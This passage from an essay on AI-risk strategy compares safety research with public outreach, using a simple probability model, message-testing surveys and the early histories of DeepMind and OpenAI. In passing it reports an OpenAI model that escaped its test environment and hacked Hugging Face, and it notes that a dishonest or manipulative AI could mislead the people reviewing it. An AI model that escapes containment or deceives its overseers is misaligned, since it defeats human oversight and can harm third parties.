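*g·l* + (1 − *g*)·*s*

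The first term covers cases where governments gain time, and the second covers the rest. The table gives the result for two values of *s*, assuming *g* is 0.2 and *l* is 0.5.

| Change | If *s* starts at 0.1 | If *s* starts at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.18 overall | 0.108 overall |
| Add ten points to *g* | +0.04 | +0.049 |
| Add ten points to *s* | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| Double *s* | +0.08 | +0.008 |
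| Add ten points to *l* | +0.02 | +0.02 |

A point on *s* is worth more than a point on *g* in both columns. But when research has very poor prospects, it may be unrealistic to expect a ten-point gain from it. Doubling a 1% chance would be a remarkable achievement, and it would add less than one percentage point overall.

Raising *g* by one point adds *l* − *s* points to the overall chance, and raising *s* by one point adds 1 − *g*. If *s* is 0.1, these gains are 0.4 and 0.8, so governance is the better use of resources only when raising *g* by a point takes less than half as much as raising *s* by a point. If *s* is 0.01, the threshold rises to about 61%. Nobody has measured the resources needed for either, and estimates differ enormously.

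The table slightly undervalues research, because a discovery that helps researchers finish on time would usually also help them if they had longer. If research adds ten percentage points to both *s* and *l*, the gain is 0.1. Research on measurement could also raise *g* by making a treaty easier to enforce.

Putting the public strictly first makes sense only if *s* is near zero and likely to stay there. Success then depends almost entirely on *g·l*, so it is very unlikely unless governments first secure more time. But research done now could still raise *l*, and officials might secure that time without waiting for voters. The public-first view therefore also assumes that the research can wait until the extra time begins, and that only public understanding will raise *g*.

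In 2013 Yudkowsky apparently thought *g* was very low. He ranked threats from easiest to hardest for people to understand: asteroids, global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and AI. He thought the government stopped understanding somewhere between engineered viruses and nanotechnology. Amodei replied that the US military's research agency had once declined to fund some synthetic biology because of safety concerns, and that the geneticist George Church had helped persuade President Obama to spend $100 million on research. Karnofsky thought it was not very hard to get powerful people to support caution once a technology had implications for national security. The interest governments showed in AI in 2023 suggests Karnofsky was closer to the truth about getting their attention, though getting their attention falls far short of getting a treaty.

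MIRI now assumes a very low *s*. In the comments on its 2024 update, one critic warned that the institute would lose credibility if it stressed how hard alignment was and researchers then seemed to make progress. In reply, a defender of the strategy accepted that the premise was crucial. The defender did not expect anyone to solve alignment in time, but would be far less keen on government intervention without that belief.

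### If AI systems do the safety research

The research-first case assumes that the scarce workers are human. Karnofsky already doubted this at the 2013 meeting. He thought safe superintelligence was such a hard problem that people should not try to solve it until they had AI tools that could make the work many times easier. He had in mind tools somewhat like a map service, which shows a route and leaves the driving to the user.

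Yudkowsky replied that AI might improve too quickly for people to use the tools, that the tools might arrive when there was little time left, and that it was not clear that anyone could build an AI that was both safe and extremely helpful with this problem. Karnofsky himself said that the tool's reasoning might be too complicated for a person to read, so people would need a second AI to explain it, which might manipulate them.

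Steinhardt thought that AI below human level would not hugely affect the development of later AI. That looks less likely now, since MATS reports that AI has already raised the standard new safety researchers must meet. If AI systems take over much of the work, the shortage of people with original ideas matters less, but it may matter more that too few people can tell a good result from a bad one.

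Whether this favours research or outreach depends on how long people take to check the results. Suppose automated research raises *l* to 0.8 but *s* to only 0.15, because people need extra time for checking. Raising *g* by ten points would then add 0.065, compared with 0.04 before. If people can check the results quickly, and *s* rises to 0.5 while *l* rises to 0.6, the same increase in *g* would add only 0.01.

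A computer can verify each step of a proof about the Löbian obstacle, even if another machine wrote it, but no such procedure can confirm that a proposed goal would be harmless in a world nobody has seen yet, and a dishonest system could mislead its reviewers. Stating problems carefully, which Yudkowsky thought took up to 80% of the effort, could therefore become more valuable as AI takes over the rest.

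Automated research could also shorten the time available, because the same systems can work on making AI more capable. A company would have to decide how much of the systems' effort to devote to safety. Its rivals, its investors and the law would influence that decision, and voters could press for more safety work even if they couldn't follow any of the research.

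## Do explanations change what general audiences believe and support?

Voters won't press for more safety research unless something makes them care about it. A ten-minute video about superintelligent AI could affect a viewer in four separate ways. She may name AI when asked what could end humanity. She may understand why AI that does AI research could improve suddenly. She may also become afraid, and she may support a new law or write to her representative about it. The public-first view depends on understanding, which researchers have measured least.

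### The Existential Risk Observatory's experiments

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that informs the public about threats to human survival, ran its first experiment in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT. Georgiadis (2023), in *Paper summary the effectiveness of AI existential risk*, reports that 500 American and Dutch adults, in ten surveys of 50 people each, answered the same questions online before and after reading an article or watching a video. The materials included a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's warnings, a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie, and articles from *Vox*, *Salon* and the *Washington Post*.

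To measure awareness, Georgiadis asked participants to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a hundred years, and counted them as more aware if they added AI to the list or moved it up after reading an article or watching a video. On average, 40% did so, with a range of 26% to 64% depending on the article or video. Participants also estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction within the century. Their average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it more than articles did.

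The list is a poor measure of lasting awareness, because anyone who has just read that AI might kill everyone will probably remember AI a few minutes later. Georgiadis also counted people as unaffected if they moved AI down the list, so even random changes would have looked like an increase. The average estimate does not have this second problem, but neither measure had a control group of people who read about something else.

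Nobody questioned the participants again later. Georgiadis, citing earlier research, wrote that about half of such effects tend to persist. The Existential Risk Observatory had previously quoted the same proportion for newspaper opinion articles, which it said change the minds of 15% to 20% of their readers. If half the change lasted here, the average estimate would remain 3.4 points above where it started.

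A commenter on the summary objected that frightening people should not count as a success, and suggested asking whether society should fund research to make AI safer. Someone who holds the research-first view might also prefer that measure. The commenter assumed that most people already had some idea of robots taking over the world, but the reply was that more than 90% of participants had not listed AI, robots or anything similar before the experiment.

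In April 2023 the Observatory tested seven news items on 350 Americans, again with 50 people per item. Its follow-up study added a question about how concerned people were.

| News item | Change in average estimate of extinction from AI | Change in average concern, on a scale of 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| *TIME* article by Yudkowsky | +11 points | +1.3 |
| CNN interview with Stuart Russell | +9 points | +1.5 |
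| CNBC interview with the psychologist Gary Marcus | +9 points | +1.3 |
| *The Economist* on how to stop AI going rogue | About +8 points | +1.5 |
| Fox News video of the White House responding to concerns | About +8 points | +0.7 |
| *TIME* article by Otto Barten, the Observatory's director, and Roman Yampolskiy | About +4 points | +1.3 |
| Fox News article on Geoffrey Hinton | About +4 points | +0.9 |

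Believing that a disaster is likely is evidently different from worrying about it. The Fox News video raised the estimate twice as much as Barten's article but raised concern only about half as much. With 50 people per item, some of these differences may be due to chance. The Observatory thought trust in the outlet might explain them, since more than 80% of participants trusted *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC and *TIME* to some degree, compared with about 58% for Fox News. But the items also differed in content, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of the outlet from that of the message.

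The Existential Risk Observatory also asked the 300 participants in *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI* about a six-month pause in training systems more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The share who wanted laboratories to pause rose from 24% to 39%. The share who wanted the government to impose a pause, if the laboratories did not, rose from 22% to 35%. These are large changes for one short article or video, though most people still did not say yes. The Observatory reported that a majority wanted a pause or were open to one, but that majority includes people who answered "maybe". Counted that way, 61% already favoured a laboratory pause before they saw the article or video.

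Support for a pause also differed by outlet. After watching the CNN or CNBC interview, 54% wanted laboratories to pause, but support fell in a Fox News group. Participants also rated how likely they were to vote in a referendum on a pause. The average rose by 1.5 points out of ten for the CNN interview and for Yudkowsky's article, but by only 0.1 for the Fox News article. The experiment measured what people thought they would do, since nobody had to vote, sign anything or give up any time.

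The Observatory has repeatedly asked new groups of Americans to name the three most likely causes of extinction. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share who named AI without prompting rose from 7% in December 2022 to 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. The Observatory thinks the latest rise may have come from faster progress in AI and news about AI systems that escaped control. It warns that the 34% means little by itself, partly because some participants did not take the questions seriously. The figure also includes anyone who wrote "robots", an idea they could have got from *The Terminator*. The trend is better evidence than any single figure, and it suggests that news events can get more people thinking of AI than any explainer has reached.

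### Fear and hope

Johanna Roniger's master's dissertation at Oxford, summarised in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, had a better design because it compared 1,200 Americans who read messages with different emotional tones against a control group. The frightening message raised people's perception of the risk the most, but the hopeful one increased support for regulation more. The hopeful message also persuaded people that regulation could work, and this belief seemed to matter even more than fear. Fear had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. Both messages made people more willing to read about and discuss the risks.

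A campaigner who judges a message by how much it frightens people could therefore choose the wrong one, because people who think catastrophe is likely but that governments can do nothing about it have little reason to support a law. Roniger's results also fit the research-first argument that governments need something workable to require. If researchers can offer a credible safety test, campaigners can use it to make a better case for a law.

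*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three larger experiments, with 10,800 participants in all, on a different question, whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms.

### Message tests since 2025

Wilson ran a pilot study to support his call for a mass movement. He gave one of four short texts to each of 100 Americans, 20 of them his friends and relatives. The texts used experts' warnings, machines that take their goals literally, an analogy for superintelligence, and a story about people gradually losing control. None was mainly about AI improving AI. After about three minutes of reading, 79% of participants said they were more concerned, and around 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

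Wilson asked people how the text had changed them only after they had read it. They could guess which answer he wanted because the text was persuasive, and some may have read it as a favour to him. He also reported a moderate effect on concern, but his statistic, Cohen's *f*, measures how much the four texts differed from one another, so it would be zero if all four had doubled people's concern. The story about gradual loss of control scored highest, but the differences between the texts could easily have come from chance (*p* = 0.18 for concern and 0.40 for regulation).

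A live audience at Harvard had more time to consider the arguments. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk there on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then spent about 35 minutes responding to questions and counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin and another 13 taking questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers of 89 people who completed surveys both before and after. The respondents' average estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

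| How much they had already heard | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered their estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers' views shifted most, as one would expect if the arguments were new to them. But the attendees had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and only one of the 89 had heard nothing about the subject. Their median estimate was already about 50% before the talk, compared with 5% among AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023. The survey had no control group, and Soares was promoting his own book.

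Participants also became more confident in their estimates, particularly the newcomers. Kestin and Soares found that people who raised their estimates tended to gain confidence, and took this as a sign that these people were updating their beliefs with greater clarity. But people can also become surer of an idea because a speaker presented it well. Asking the audience to explain why a clever machine might not share human aims would have helped to distinguish between these explanations. The Observatory and Wilson did not report a test of understanding either.

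In October 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI, showed 1,063 Americans short messages about possible harms from AI. The 18 messages covered six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that messages about jobs and children did best and those about existential risk did worst. It states in its abstract that existential risk came last in every demographic group, but it also reports that the theme came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

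Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, they engage more with dangers they can relate to their own lives, and they underestimate exponential growth. The third would be a particular problem for anyone explaining an intelligence explosion. But the researchers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of these mechanisms in communication about AI.

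A forced choice shows only which messages people prefer. The least popular of 18 messages might still persuade many people who hear it alone, as the Observatory's results suggest. The most popular message might also achieve little. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected them with political action, often because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

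*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of tests that the research firm Engagious ran in the summer of 2026. Groups of conservative and liberal men and women listened to scripts and turned a dial to show their reactions. The first script cited warnings about catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, more details came out about an incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and future catastrophes now seemed plausible to them.

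The comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one change, because Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, and admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. It also did not report how many people took part or who paid for the research. The result still makes sense, because listeners have to imagine less of the path to catastrophe once an AI system has actually done something similar.

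Participants in the first round supported all six policies Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies. This support counts against the claim that voters will demand rules only once they understand the intelligence explosion. But none of the six policies would stop a company from building superintelligence, and support for a halt might depend much more on believing in the danger.

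### The deficit model

Science communicators have argued for decades over whether teaching people the facts makes them support science. Critics coined the term "deficit model" for the belief that people oppose or ignore science because they lack facts. They argue that people also judge science by their values, their interests and whom they trust. The public-first view resembles the deficit model when it assumes that people ignore superintelligence mainly because nobody has explained it to them.

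In 2008, Nick Allum and colleagues combined 193 national surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more scientific facts had slightly more favourable attitudes to science in general. The relationship varied little between cultures but more between areas of science. This correlation can't show whether knowledge changes attitudes, since people who like science may also learn more about it.

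The study applies only partly to AI. It suggests that teaching people how a neural network works would do little to change their opinions. But a campaigner who explains that AI might escape human control is making a specific argument about danger rather than teaching general facts. Campaigners also usually want people to become less favourable to a technology, and the experiments above show that a short message can have that effect, at least for a few minutes.

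In 2012 Dan Kahan and colleagues reported a less encouraging result from a survey of about 1,500 American adults. Those with the most scientific knowledge and numerical skill worried slightly less about climate change, on average, than other people did. If ignorance explained the lack of worry, they should have worried most. The divide between people with different cultural values was also widest among the highest scorers. Among people who favoured hierarchy and free markets, those with higher scores were less worried, while among people with egalitarian and communal values, those with higher scores were slightly more worried.

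Kahan proposed that people use their skills to defend what their group believes. One person's opinion has almost no effect on the climate, but someone who disagrees with their group can lose friends. This explanation applies to a new topic only once groups have taken sides on it. Democrats and Republicans disagreed much less about climate change around 1990 than by 2012, so opinion on AI could also become more divided by party.

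Partisan divisions over AI are still weak. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse* quotes Shawn Patterson Jr., an analyst at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, as saying that the demand for regulation is not partisan. But Roniger found that Republicans perceived more risk than other participants yet supported regulation less. Conservatives in Engagious' groups also distrusted the idea of "more regulation" but were more willing to accept specific rules. If these results hold more widely, conservatives need more persuading about regulation than about the danger, and a longer explanation of the intelligence explosion would not do much to win their support for regulation.

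Some people may also understand the case but disagree about how much it matters. In a survey of Americans by Rethink Priorities, 59% agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI that the heads of AI companies signed, and 26% disagreed (*Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*). The most common reason for disagreeing was that other priorities, particularly climate change, were more important. This reason was given by 36% of those who disagreed, or about 9% of everyone surveyed. These people do not necessarily lack information, though an explanation of the intelligence explosion might change their minds if it convinced them that the danger was near.

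In Europe, awareness of AI rules and support for them are also linked to different factors. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) analyses correlations in survey answers and finds that people who were interested in AI and looked for information about it were more aware of the EU's rules. Support for legal requirements was more closely tied to whether people thought the existing rules were adequate, along with trust and perceived risk. These correlations cannot establish causation, but they give little reason to expect that informing people will by itself make them want stricter laws.

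### Briefing citizens for days

An article takes a few minutes to read and usually presents one side of the argument. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random, representative sample of the public and then invite some of them to study the issue. The participants read briefing materials, discuss the issue in small groups and question experts before answering the survey again. A citizens' assembly is similar but usually lasts longer and ends with recommendations.

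qfrerichs (2019), in *Deliberative Polling*, proposed such a poll on AGI. An earlier survey had found that 38% to 40% of Americans had no opinion for or against AI development, or did not know what they thought, even after reading some information about it. qfrerichs thought that a short introduction did not give people enough time to consider the possible outcomes, and that the results of a deliberative poll could guide both later surveys and the people designing AI systems.

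Organisers have since used these methods for other questions about AI. In 2023 Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave. Most accepted chatbots that act like humans, as long as users know they are talking to a machine. In 2024 Belgium invited 60 randomly chosen residents to spend three weekends discussing how Europe should approach AI. These events show that ordinary people can form detailed views on AI policy when they have time and help. Neither focused on an intelligence explosion, so they are weak evidence of what a briefed public would want done about one.

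A poll on that subject could test understanding by asking participants, before and after, to explain how AI research might speed itself up and why it might not. The organisers would need to choose the briefing materials carefully, because many experts disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is likely, and a panel that heard only from Soares might reach different conclusions from one that also heard from his critics. At Harvard, where Kestin put some counterarguments to Soares, only two self-described experts changed their estimates. Both lowered them, but two people are far too few to establish a pattern.

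Even a well-run poll would inform only its participants. Anyone who believes that politicians act only under pressure from voters would still have to persuade millions of people who had not spent a weekend on the subject. qfrerichs thought it unrealistic to expect every citizen to become well informed about every threat to humanity. On that view, a deliberative poll could partly replace mass education, because decision-makers could learn from it what an informed public would want.

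## Can explaining the Singularity do harm?

People can understand and believe an explanation of superintelligence and still respond in ways that make matters worse. The same explanation that leads one person to write to their representative may lead another to try to build superintelligence before someone less careful does. Opponents of outreach also fear that it draws concern away from the harms AI is already causing, damages the credibility of the people giving the warning, persuades listeners that they can do nothing, or makes AI a partisan issue.

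### Attention hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) describes several ways true information can cause harm or help someone cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a capable physicist needs. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to an idea that someone may then act on, even if the idea is already public. For example, someone who wants to attack a country doesn't know which of countless methods would work best. If the country's experts mostly discuss viruses, he learns that viruses are worth trying.

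Good published his argument in 1965, so explaining the intelligence explosion today doesn't reveal a secret. But it may still persuade an ambitious person that an intelligence explosion is the most important thing to work on. Unlike the enemy in Bostrom's main examples, this person may want to cure diseases, get rich or keep worse people from controlling the machine. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard also covers only true information, so it excludes explanations of an intelligence explosion if one is impossible, though people who believe in it could still start a race.

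Bostrom did not recommend silence. Clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can make it look valuable. For example, *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He accepted that work on existential risk might do more harm than good, but he liked to believe that it reduces the risk on balance. He catalogued hazards but did not try to measure them.

### DeepMind's first investor

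The best-documented case began at the Singularity Summit, the conference the Singularity Institute ran to explain the Singularity. In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former games designer, gave a talk there on building AGI. Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, mainly because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the conference. Yudkowsky introduced the two men, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023). Hassabis then went to a party at Thiel's house and used their shared love of chess to start a conversation.

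Thiel invested £1.4 million of the first £2 million DeepMind raised. He had told the previous year's Summit that he worried less about a robot uprising than about the Singularity taking too long to come. So the institute's conference had connected someone who wanted to build AGI with an investor who wanted it sooner.

DeepMind's founders also knew the warnings. One of them, Shane Legg, had commented on the blog where Yudkowsky wrote before LessWrong, and the Singularity Institute had given him a prize for his work. Metz and colleagues write that the founders thought their understanding of the risks made them uniquely able to protect the world. Tallinn, later one of the main donors to AI safety, invested in DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and ended up owning about 1% of the company.

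### From DeepMind to OpenAI and Anthropic

About two years after meeting Thiel, Hassabis had lunch with Elon Musk at SpaceX. Musk said he wanted to colonise Mars in case of disaster on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work unless superintelligent machines followed people there and destroyed them too. Musk had not thought of that danger. The warning soon led him to invest in DeepMind, which was trying to build such machines, so that he could be closer to the technology.

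Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In May he told Musk in an email, which later became public, that people almost certainly could not stop AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In July Musk quarrelled with Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, who hoped that people would merge with machines and called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans. A few weeks later Musk had dinner with Altman and several researchers, and by the end of the year they had founded OpenAI.

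Dario Amodei later led OpenAI's work on the language model GPT-3. He disliked the commercial direction OpenAI took after its deal with Microsoft, and in 2021 he and about 15 colleagues founded Anthropic to build AI under tighter controls. Within a few years Anthropic had accepted $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google. The founders of each new company did not trust an existing one to build AI safely, and each company became another competitor.

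In February 2023 Altman tweeted that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", according to the newsletter Smoking Robot, which reproduces the tweet. He added that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI and had helped DeepMind get funding when the subject was far from respectable. Altman may have been exaggerating to tease a critic, but the introduction to Thiel that Metz and colleagues describe supports his claim about DeepMind. Two months before the tweet, Yudkowsky had written that, as far as he could remember, he and Altman had never met, so any influence on Altman probably came through Yudkowsky's writing and through other people.

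### Would the companies have existed anyway?

The forum post *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities* suggests that warnings about AI spur its development by advertising how powerful it could be, and that each new ability then makes the warnings more believable. One commenter imagined an entrepreneur hearing that a machine could kill everyone and concluding that anything so powerful must also be able to make him a billionaire. Others replied that money and status would have driven the research anyway.

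Hibbard made a similar argument when he and Muehlhauser discussed in 2012 whether anyone could slow AI down. He listed motives that would keep it going, none of which depends on having heard of a Singularity. Employers want to replace workers, investors want an edge in the market, armies want to process information from the battlefield, and doctors want to understand disease.

Later that year, Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students published a paper on a neural network that could recognise objects unusually well. The Chinese company Baidu offered them $12 million, and Hinton responded with an auction. DeepMind dropped out early, Microsoft followed, and Google won at $44 million. The bidders were responding to a result in image recognition, so large companies would evidently have invested heavily in AI even if nobody had warned about superintelligence.

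DeepMind, however, raised its money two years before that auction, when few investors were interested. Hassabis had been planning a career in AI since he was about 20, so without Thiel he might have found another investor, or he might have had to wait until 2012 or 2013. The Summit may therefore have brought DeepMind forward by two or three years, though nobody can check this estimate. OpenAI's effect is harder to judge. Google already had the researchers and the computers, but it hurried out its own chatbot only after ChatGPT appeared, so OpenAI probably sped up the commercial race.

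Even if warnings brought powerful AI forward, silence might have been worse. If they brought it forward by two years but brought serious safety research forward by ten, researchers would have eight more years to work before powerful AI arrived than if nobody had spoken. If they brought the research forward by only one year, researchers would have one year less. Without the warnings, different companies might also have built AI, and they might have taken fewer precautions.

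This harm came from a narrow audience. Thiel, Musk, Hassabis and Altman had money or technical skill, or knew people who did, while an ordinary voter who hears that superintelligence is possible cannot start a company to build it. This history is awkward for people on the research-first side who would rather persuade rich donors and gifted researchers than the public. Musk, for example, gave $10 million to safety research in 2015 and helped to found OpenAI the same year. Excluding the public wouldn't have kept these men from hearing about superintelligence, but it would have been even harder to keep them out of a public conference or away from a bestselling book.

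### Governments that race

Officials could respond to the idea as Musk did, but with far more money. In 2012, Muehlhauser feared this kind of arms race even as he suggested that governments treat superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction.

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI, made a public case for winning such a race in *Situational Awareness*, a free online essay. He thought AI systems could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Companies could then run vast numbers of copies, which might make a decade's progress in algorithms in a year or less. He expected the resulting superintelligence to give whichever country had it an overwhelming military advantage, and he feared that China would steal the key methods from poorly guarded American laboratories. He wanted the United States to secure the laboratories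 and stay ahead, and he expected that by 2027 or 2028 its government would take over the effort to build superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner also intended this as an argument for safety. A country with a lead of only a few weeks can't risk pausing, whereas a country with a comfortable lead can use some of it to check that its machines are under control. Bostrom had already described how such a plan might fail. Methods may leak faster when the gap between two countries is larger, because the follower has more to copy. The leader's extra research then does not lengthen its lead, and both countries reach more dangerous technology sooner. Aschenbrenner's answer was much tighter security, so the two disagree largely about how long a government can keep a secret. But laboratory security would not keep the essay's argument from readers in Beijing, because the essay is public.

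In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Muehlhauser had feared this response, but nobody has shown that the essay caused it. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT or the essay appeared, so officials already saw AI as a contest. The US government has since adopted the term "super intelligence", which shows that the idea has spread but doesn't show what policy will result. The evidence that explanations push governments to race is much weaker than the evidence about DeepMind. The possible harm is greater, though, because a government can keep spending when investors would stop.

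Aschenbrenner's readers could understand the intelligence explosion and still want to speed it up. Someone campaigning for a halt therefore has to explain why winning the race would not protect the winner, not just how quickly AI could improve.

### Distraction from present harms

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender replied in a joint statement with Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They argued that the letter focused on imaginary dangers instead of real ones, such as companies exploiting workers, taking people's data and flooding the internet with synthetic text and images that repeat prejudices. They also objected to describing AI as a powerful mind, because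 this makes the product sound impressive and hides who is responsible for what it does.

The objection is partly about values. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) defines longtermism as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. Someone who accepts it may consider a small reduction in the risk of extinction more important than building a hospital. Critics can reasonably fear that such a person, in charge of a budget, would spend little on fixing biased hiring software. But many people who aren't longtermists also worry about superintelligence, because they expect it within their lifetimes.

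Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, appeared in *PNAS* in 2025. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but did not make them less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

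This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that hearing about one danger makes people forget another. The samples were large, and registering the plans made it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. But a participant could express great concern about every danger without giving anything up, whereas a legislator with time for one bill or an editor with one front page has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi also measured reactions to a few headlines, which cannot show the effect of years of coverage. A closer test would be to have people divide a fixed budget among different harms, and a better one would be to track what legislators and funders did.

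There is less evidence about decision-makers. Before the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, more than 100 trade unions, charities and other signatories complained in an open letter that the British government had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. The summit's focus on the most advanced models partly supports their complaint. But without that focus, the government might not have held a summit on bias and workers' rights, since its AI taskforce was originally meant to promote AI as well as make it safe. The EU's AI Act covers both hiring software and models with systemic risk, so policymakers can address one danger without neglecting the other.

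### Early and mistaken alarms

A warning can also do harm if listeners remember it as wrong. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, collected several of Yudkowsky's early predictions in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. As a young man in 1999, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to wipe out humanity by default. Around 2001 he thought his own small group might build an AI more intelligent than people, probably by 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel thought people were deferring to Yudkowsky too much, though he accepted that Yudkowsky had perhaps thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else and had developed many of the first arguments. Garfinkel later wrote that he should have either defended his claim about deference more explicitly or dropped it.

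Listeners who can't judge an argument about AI have to judge the speaker, so a mistaken forecast about nanotechnology is relevant to them even though it doesn't refute the argument. Bostrom calls a related danger a signaling hazard. Some topics attract cranks, so able researchers avoid them to protect their reputations, and important questions go unstudied. If a public campaign made AI safety look eccentric, it could drive away some of the senior researchers the field most needs.

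A correct warning can look wrong for years. Suppose someone rightly says that the chance of catastrophe is 5% a year. The chance of ten years without one is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the public will probably see no catastrophe in that time and may conclude that the speaker was wrong. The speaker could avoid this by stating the annual probability clearly and describing events short of catastrophe that would show whether the danger was growing.

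Research on weather warnings suggests that the effect is real. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in places with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. But people in those places had received many tornado warnings, while most people had never heard Yudkowsky's early predictions. The share of Americans who name AI as a likely cause of extinction has risen sharply since 2022, so the old mistakes do not seem to have stopped the wider public from taking the risk seriously. Experts and journalists who know about those mistakes may respond differently, but nobody has measured how much.

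The tone of a warning may matter as much as its accuracy. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on Astral Codex Ten, contrasts two groups within AI safety. One thinks that moderate language keeps academics, companies and governments willing to listen. The other, MIRI, thinks the public is tired of cautious messages and would respond to a plain one. Alexander points out that each group sincerely holds the position it also considers better publicity. In *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025), Yudkowsky accepts that some people might be turned off but says that someone has to describe what is happening and see how the world responds.

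Each group may be right about its own audience. A blunt message that wins over voters may embarrass a professor who is asking her department to hire a safety researcher. If both groups are right, they will hinder each other only when outsiders treat them as a single movement, as journalists often do.

### Fatalism

In April 2022 Yudkowsky gave the clearest example of a message that might make people give up. He announced, supposedly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). He wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard.

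He meant the post to keep people working, though someone who saw only the title would have missed this. He defined dignity as an improvement in the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so doubling the odds always adds the same amount of dignity. Raising them from 1:1,000 to 2:1,000 counts as much as raising them from 1:1 to 2:1, although the first adds about a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of survival and the second adds 17 points. Researchers who thought their work almost hopeless could therefore still see a reason to do it well.

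Fatalism about AI's arrival is different from fatalism about surviving it. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, criticises leading proponents of AI for treating superintelligence as inevitable. People who believe this have little reason to support a halt, but may have a strong reason to join the race to build it, as Altman's email to Musk shows. The usual explanation of the intelligence explosion can make superintelligence seem inevitable, because it describes a chain of machines improving one another and hardly mentions the people who could decide to stop.

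There is little experimental evidence that frightening messages paralyse people. In Roniger's study, even the frightening message made people more willing to read about the risks and discuss them. A much larger climate change study, reported by Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues in 2024, tested 11 kinds of message on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Messages designed to produce negative emotions increased people's willingness to share information by 12%, more than any other kind. But none of the messages made people do more of a tedious task that paid for tree planting, and several made them do less. Sharing a post takes a few seconds, so willingness to share is a poor guide to whether someone will still be campaigning a year later. Neither study followed people for long enough to test for despair.

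### Party politics

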